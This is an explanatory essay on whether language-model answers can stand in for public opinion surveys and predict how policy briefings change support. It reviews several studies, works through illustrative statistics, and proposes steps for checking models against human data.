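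Knowledge from training had more influence when the text left the answer open. The score fell to 85% with vague passages and to 80% with contradictory ones. With no relevant passage, Claude and Qwen often responded that the information was missing and then answered from memory anyway. In the German test, 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. Peters and colleagues also cite ClashEval, a 2024 test by Wu, Wu and Zou, as evidence that models are more likely to keep the answer they learned in training when their confidence in it is higher and when the text departs further from it.

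This suggests that a model given a briefing will probably accept a clear figure but interpret a vague description according to its own expectations. "The scheme would cost $240 million a year" leaves much less room for those expectations than "the scheme would be expensive". Models may be harder to persuade about policy than about film directors, since earlier research that Jeripity Venkata summarises found them harder to persuade about facts that change over time.

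Accepting a fact changes a model's support for a policy only if the fact differs from what the model already assumed and is relevant to its support. Suppose one model estimated that the bus scheme would cost $400 million a year and another estimated $100 million. The true cost of $240 million gives the first model a reason to become more supportive and the second a reason to become less so. The two models could therefore move in opposite directions after the same accurate briefing, even if higher costs reduce support in both and the wording affects neither.

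### Testing the bus briefing

Models accept most clear statements, so varying whether a briefing is true may reveal little about whether they respond to reasons. Varying the briefing's relevance, or the size of an effect it describes, is more promising. This works even for an invented policy, where the model can't know what is true.

For the bus scheme, a researcher could write both briefings again with the cost doubled to $480 million a year, which is $48 per resident or $4.8 billion over ten years. Every version should state the population and the expected number of passengers, so that all readers can do the same sums. The average ratings, invented here, might look like this:

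| Wording | $240 million a year | $480 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| "Invest" a yearly sum per resident | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| "Make taxpayers spend" a ten-year total | 6.1 | 5.8 |

Doubling the cost lowers support by 0.3 points with either wording, and switching from the friendly to the hostile wording lowers it by 1.1 points at either cost. This model responds to the cost, but the wording has nearly four times the effect. A researcher who compared only the friendly briefing on the cheap scheme with the hostile briefing on the expensive one would find a fall of 1.4 points, and could easily attribute it all to the facts. If each average comes from 100 independent answers with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the effect of doubling the cost has a 95% margin of about ±0.3, so it would be barely distinguishable from chance.

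The table doesn't show which part of the wording matters. The two briefings differ in their verbs and in how they express the cost, so the researcher would need more versions that change only one of these at a time.

A last version could keep the hostile tone but replace the cost with an irrelevant fact, such as the bill's length of 240 pages. If support falls as much as it does after the hostile text about the cost, the model is probably reacting to the tone. If support falls only when the text mentions the cost, and falls further when the stated cost doubles, sycophancy is a poor explanation, because the model gets the same hint about what the asker wants to hear from every hostile text.

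## Can model answers stand in for public opinion?

A ministry planning a carbon tax might want to know current opinion (how many people support the tax now), informed opinion (how many would support it if they knew what it does), or the effect of information (how much support a particular leaflet would add or remove). Informed opinion equals current opinion plus the effect, so any two of them give the third. But a model can be right about one and wrong about the other two, as in this invented example.

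| | Support now | Support after the leaflet | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| Model A | 41% | 43% | +2 |
| Model B | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Model C | 55% | 50% | −5 |

Model A would closely match an ordinary opinion poll but would poorly predict the leaflet's effect. Model B predicts the effect correctly but misestimates current public support. Model C gives the right figure for informed opinion only because it overestimates current support by 15 points and underestimates the leaflet's effect by the same amount.

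Informed opinion also depends on which information people are given, as KFF's polling on Medicaid work requirements showed. A claim that "the informed public" would back a policy means little unless we know what that public has read.

### Current opinion

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared models' simulated survey answers with real people's answers. They gave models descriptions of people from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which had more than 17,000 respondents. The models then answered the study's 30 policy questions as those people, on abortion, guns, health care, immigration, trade and the environment. The paper is an unfinished draft from January 2026. Its abstract mentions 18 models, but its tables cover about 30, many of them small.

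Claude 3 Haiku did best at predicting individual answers, matching 72% of them. Based on the draft's figures, always giving the majority answer would have matched about 57%, so the personal details helped, but the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

Errors about individuals partly cancelled out in the totals. For six of the models, this table shows the median gap between simulated and real support across the 30 policies, in percentage points.

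| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 12.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash was typically within 7 points for the whole population, although it missed by 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. This is probably because the errors offset each other in the total. For example, the simulated Democrats may be too supportive of a policy and the simulated Republicans too opposed. The total would then be wrong in a state with a different balance of parties. It is also a poor guide to the effect of a briefing, which might move the parties differently.

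Shor and colleagues attribute much of the error to stereotypes. They measured how strongly each personal characteristic predicted the real and simulated answers, and found that the models relied heavily on party for every policy. They found much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately. Research from Pew fits this account. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The simulated responses also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

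Shor and colleagues also conclude that accuracy is much worse for rarer groups, such as Black Republicans. Their detailed results, which are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, only partly support this. The model's average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27 points) than for White Republicans (29 points). But the simulated majority seems to have matched the survey majority on only half of the policies for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for White Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

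Their most quoted result is that the order of the personal details changes estimated support. They shuffled the order of each of 200 respondents' demographic and ideological details 100 times, without changing the wording. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates was 6 points for increasing border patrols and 20 points for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. It was ten points or more for 13 of the 30 policies.

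This test used only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old in 2026. The range across 100 runs is the gap between the two most extreme results. The standard deviation was between 1 and 4 points, so a typical reordering changed the results much less. Some of the variation might have occurred even with the order unchanged. Still, a researcher who runs a simulation once can't tell whether the result is extreme, and a 10-point error could easily be larger than the effect of a briefing.

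### The effect of information

*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether a model's success at reproducing current opinion is a reason to trust its predictions about how opinion changes. It used data from an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to none. Some interventions conveyed facts, such as the statement that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that climate change is happening, mainly because of human activity. Others were exercises, such as writing a letter to a child who will read it in 25 years.

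Three small, cheap models played each participant. They received the person's age, education, possessions, politics and other details, together with the text of the intervention if the person had been given one. The effect of an intervention is the average answer of the people who received it minus the average answer of those who received nothing. Li and Ji calculated this for each intervention in each country, with both the real and the simulated answers, and compared the two. These are the average errors for support for climate policies, on a scale from 0 to 100:

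| | Error in a person's support | Error in an intervention's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 13.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.1 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.2 | 6.5 |

The two kinds of accuracy appear to go together in this table, where both columns rank the rows in the same order, but the link is weaker across countries and prompts. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation across countries between the error about individuals' policy support and the error about effects on it was only 0.15. Asking the model to infer each person's values and beliefs before answering lowered its error about effects on policy support from 5.9 to 3.5 points. In a smaller development sample, the same prompt slightly raised its error about individuals' policy support, from 15.4 to 16.4 points.

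One of the two further experiments that Li and Ji used shows a larger split, although it measured climate beliefs and actions rather than policy support. Showing the model the real answers of similar people gave the smallest error about individuals (21 points) but an error of 19 points about effects. Asking it to infer values first gave the largest error about individuals (30 points) but an error of only 4 points about effects. Choosing the prompt with the most realistic-looking answers would therefore have given worse estimates of effects.

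GPT-4o-mini mostly overestimated the interventions' effects on policy support, by 6.2 points for exercises in imagination, 5.5 for facts and arguments, and 3.8 for appeals to group norms. The average, weighted by the number of interventions of each kind, is about 5.2 points, so overestimation accounts for most of the model's 5.9-point error. Errors in the direction of an effect were most prominent for behaviour, which the experiment measured by having people do a tedious task to have trees planted.

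Sampling noise in the human data limits how accurate any prediction can appear. With 62 countries and 12 groups, there are only about 80 people per group in each country. If individual support has a standard deviation of 18 points, the measured effect has a standard error of 18 × √(2/80), or about 2.8 points, and even a perfect forecast would differ from it by about 2.3 points on average. Gemini's error of 3.3 points is only about 1 point more than that. The noise also weakens any correlation between the two kinds of error across countries, so the correlation of 0.15 probably understates how closely they are related.

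The regression isn't quite a competing forecast either, because it was fitted to answers from the same experiment. According to the notes on the results, Li and Ji fitted it to all the groups together using only personal details, although their description of the methods mentions a separate regression for each group. A single regression of that kind would predict almost no effect for any intervention, so the comparison would mean that GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku did worse than guessing that no intervention works.

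### Evidence that models can predict experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the material in each condition, then compared the conditions as they would with real people. The predicted effects were strongly correlated with the real ones, and about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. The working-paper version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gives a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

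Memorization can't easily explain the high correlation, because it held for studies that nobody had published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects. The correlation was also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions side by side), though expert forecasters did no better there. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the working paper's results were also weak for experiments in everyday settings and for differences in effects between demographic groups.

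Simulated groups have also reproduced human results fairly well. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o personas that answered alone, discussed the question as equals, or advised a leader who made the decision. The first experiment described a policy's results as lives saved or lives lost. The second varied the number of deaths in a military incident and asked whether the incident was deliberate. The third attributed the same proposal to different authors. When the personas answered alone, the effects matched the human ones in all three experiments. When they answered in groups, the effects were in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons.

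Five out of six is only modest evidence, since coin flips would do at least that well 11% of the time. The six comparisons also come from only three treatments, none of which is a factual briefing. One changes the framing, one changes an event and one is close to an endorsement cue. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people, which seems reasonable given evidence of this strength.

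### Why do the results differ?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of metric. A correlation shows whether a model gives higher predictions for larger effects, but it ignores errors that shift or scale every prediction equally. A model whose predictions were always twice the true effect would still have a perfect correlation, and so would one whose predictions were always 5 points too high.

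| Real effect | Model that doubles effects | Model that adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | +2 |
| −1 | −2 | +4 |
| +2 | +4 | +7 |
| +6 | +12 | +11 |

Both models' predictions correlate perfectly with the actual changes in support, but only the first model always gets the direction right. The second predicts a rise whenever support falls by less than 5 points. If a model's errors are like the first's, halving its predictions corrects them. GPT-4o-mini's errors on climate policy could be more like the second's, in which case it could predict a rise in support from a briefing that actually lowers it, even if its predictions correlate highly with real changes.

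*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that simulated effects in five experiments correlated above 0.9 with the real ones but were typically five to eight times too large. In one case where people showed no significant effect, personas built from demographic details showed a significant positive effect, and personas built from survey answers showed a significant negative one.

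Correlations also depend on how much the real effects differ from one another. If a prediction equals the real effect plus an unrelated error, the correlation is *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the real effects and *e* that of the errors. When *e* is 3 points and *s* is 5, the correlation is 0.86. When *s* is only 1.5, it falls to 0.45, even though the errors are the same size. An archive of 70 different experiments probably contains both large and negligible effects, and a model can achieve a high correlation by telling them apart. Six drafts of a leaflet about the same tax probably have similar effects, so choosing between them is harder. That choice is closer to a megastudy, where the correlations were lower.

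The kind of treatment also matters, but the evidence is inconsistent about how. Li and Ji found the smallest overestimates for appeals to norms. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments, but did worse on those that involved social norms, ethnicity or ethical dilemmas. These findings may not be comparable, because mentioning a norm in a text may differ from testing how norms govern behaviour. The most relevant result for policy briefings comes from Li and Ji's tests of facts and arguments, where asking GPT-4o-mini to infer the person's values first reduced its overestimate for policy support from 5.5 points to 0.6. Li and Ji suggest that models can follow an argument because its persuasive content is in the text, while the effect of an imagination exercise depends on what happens in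 the reader's mind.

Memorised results may still contribute to some of the successes. An unpublished experiment can test an effect that psychologists have written about for decades, such as the well-known difference in how people react to "lives saved" and "lives lost". In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. This made the models' ratings significantly less similar to people's, by an amount that varied between models. A briefing on a new bill will be unfamiliar to a model, so results on classic scenarios probably overstate how well it would do with one.

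Ashokkumar and colleagues and Li and Ji both had models play respondents, so that choice of method can't explain why Ashokkumar and colleagues got better results. There is some evidence that asking a model to predict the overall result works better when the target is current opinion. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes researchers' attempt to reproduce a survey of 996 Americans. Having the model play individuals with demographic personas produced three times as much error in the spread of answers as asking it directly for the overall result. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in the headline claim.

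The models and countries may explain more. GPT-4 was a leading model when it was released, while Li and Ji used lightweight ones. The favourable study also covered only the United States. Claude 3 Haiku's errors in estimating effects were 2.3 points larger outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, although Gemini's were about the same everywhere. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which might do much better.

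### Does disagreement between models disqualify them?

If one model predicts that a briefing will raise support and another predicts that it will lower support, at least one of them is wrong about the public. Models that disagree in this way can't be treated as interchangeable. Their disagreement alone doesn't show that both are untrustworthy, because one of them could be right every time.

Disagreement between models also limits their average accuracy. Suppose two models have a sign agreement of 68%, ignoring shifts near zero. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of the other 32% of policies, so their error rates add up to at least 32% and their average accuracy is at most 84%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two models that agree on every policy could be wrong about all of them.

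In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, three models from 2025 and 2026 predicted 340 Americans' answers to questions about vaccines. On average, GPT-5.4-mini overestimated belief that vaccines are safe by 0.67 points on a five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 underestimated it by 0.56 points, and Gemini 3 Flash was almost exactly right. Averaging the three models would have given a result within about 0.05 points of the real figure, but using only GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have given an error of more than half a point.

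The same three models all underestimated public confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety. While 43% of people had a great deal of confidence, the models' figures were 5%, 14% and 28%, an average of about 16%. A researcher without the human answers might have taken the models' agreement as confirmation that high confidence was uncommon.

Shared training is one plausible reason for shared errors. Developers collect much of the same public text, train models towards similar ideas of a good reply, and sometimes use one model's output to train another. This may partly explain why most models in the replicated survey experiments matched one another better than they matched people. The models could also agree because they have all learned something true about the public, and their answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

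Averaging several models' answers reduces error less when their errors are correlated. If each of *n* models has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With σ at 10 points and uncorrelated errors, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 4.5 points. If ρ is 0.6, averaging five models reduces it only to 8.2 points, and adding more models can't bring it below 7.7.

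Researchers who have some human data can check whether models are right more often when they agree. Using policies for which they know how people's support shifted, they could compare how often the majority of models gets the direction right when the models are unanimous and when they split. If the majority is right on 90% of the unanimous policies and 55% of the split ones, unanimity is a useful signal. If the two figures are similar, adding more models gives false reassurance.

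### Delegates and trustees

So far, the standard has been whether a model's answer matches what people say. Someone might object that a well-informed model could have a better view of a carbon tax than the public does, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a failure. Political theorists have long distinguished a *delegate*, who votes as constituents wish, from a *trustee*, who votes for what he or she judges best for them, even if they disagree. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the voters of Bristol in 1774.

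Persona answers and predictions of public opinion are attempts to build a delegate, meaning a model that reports what the public thinks. If 45% of people support the tax after reading the leaflet, the model should output 45%, whatever the merits of the tax. When the public is divided, a delegate must also report the division, which a default model giving a single answer cannot do.

A default model's answer after a briefing is at best that of a trustee, someone who uses their own judgment on the public's behalf. If the model supports a tax in 95% of runs and 45% of the public supports it, neither figure shows that the other side is wrong. Nor does the model's result show that 95% of informed people would support the tax, because people with different values can draw different conclusions from the same facts. Two people may both learn that the tax would cut emissions by 5% and raise heating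 bills by $100 a year, and one may support it while the other opposes it. A model that gives a lot of weight to emissions shows, at most, what an informed person with those priorities might say.

It is a mistake to treat a trustee's judgement as a delegate's report, as in "The model read the evidence and now supports the tax, so people would support it if they understood it." That conclusion needs evidence about people, which the model's rating doesn't provide. The mistake is easier to make with informed opinion than with the other two targets, because nobody has yet observed the informed public.

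The distinction between delegates and trustees also affects how to interpret disagreement. When two would-be delegates contradict each other about the public's response to a leaflet, one has made a factual error. But trustees, like members of a parliament, can disagree because they weigh costs and benefits differently, and a vote among them doesn't reveal a fact about the country.

Voters choose human trustees and can remove them, which gives trustees some claim to their role that models lack. A chat model's developer can change its judgement overnight, and its answer may also depend on how the user phrased the question or which politics the user revealed. If someone wants a model's judgement anyway, its reasons are more useful than its rating, because a reader can check whether they are true and whether they omit an important drawback.

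### What it would take to check a model

Given the problems above, a useful version of the human check that Wali and Tayyab recommend would include at least these steps:

1. Decide which of the three targets matters, and fix the model version, the prompt and the largest acceptable error before seeing any results. For a choice between two leaflets, the direction of the difference may be enough. A forecast of a referendum needs the level of support.
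2. Choose about 20 provisions similar to the ones the model will later have to handle. Have people answer before and after the briefing, and have a control group answer twice without it. The results must be new, so that the model can't have read them.
3. Run the model on the same provisions, with placebo texts and with the personal details in several orders. Compare its shifts with the human ones, and also with cheap alternatives, such as guessing that nothing changes or that support always rises.
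4. Use half of the provisions to work out a correction, such as halving every effect, and try it on the other half. A correction that works only on the provisions used to calculate it is worthless.

All of this requires a lot of human data. Suppose the changes in individual answers on a 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 400 people reading the briefing and 400 in the control group, the margin of error on the human effect is about ±0.4 points. If a provision's real effect is smaller than that, the researcher won't know whether the model should have predicted a rise or a fall in support. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

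The number of provisions matters as much as the number of people. If a model gets the direction right on 15 of 20 provisions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. That range is too wide to show whether the model is close to chance or accurate enough for many purposes.

A researcher who surveys people about a briefing to check a model's answers already has the public's answer for that briefing and doesn't need the model. The check is useful only if its result carries over to other briefings, and Li and Ji's results suggest that it may not carry over to a different kind of text or a different country. A campaign that tests hundreds of similar messages could recover the cost of the check, but a ministry with one leaflet would do better to spend the money testing it on people.

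Models can also supplement a human survey. Suppose 500 people answer a question, and a model answers as each of them and as 20,000 other people whose real views are unknown. The researcher averages the model's answers for the 20,000, then corrects that average by the average difference between the 500 people's answers and the model's answers for them. With the best weighting and a very large number of simulated answers, this reduces the variance of the estimate by a proportion *r*², where *r* is the correlation between people's answers and the model's answers for them. If *r* is 0.4, the variance falls by 16%, which makes the estimate as precise as one from a survey of about 595 people without the model.

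van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when methods of this type improve the precision of experiments and how to divide a budget between people and model predictions. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved estimates from an unrepresentative human sample. Since the people in the survey correct the model's average error, a biased model does much less damage here than it would on its own.

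The gain might not require a language model. In the vaccine study, a simple statistical model given the same six personal details matched people's answers better than the language model did in four of six comparisons, and about as well in the other two. It too needed human answers to learn from, but anyone carrying out the check above would already have them.
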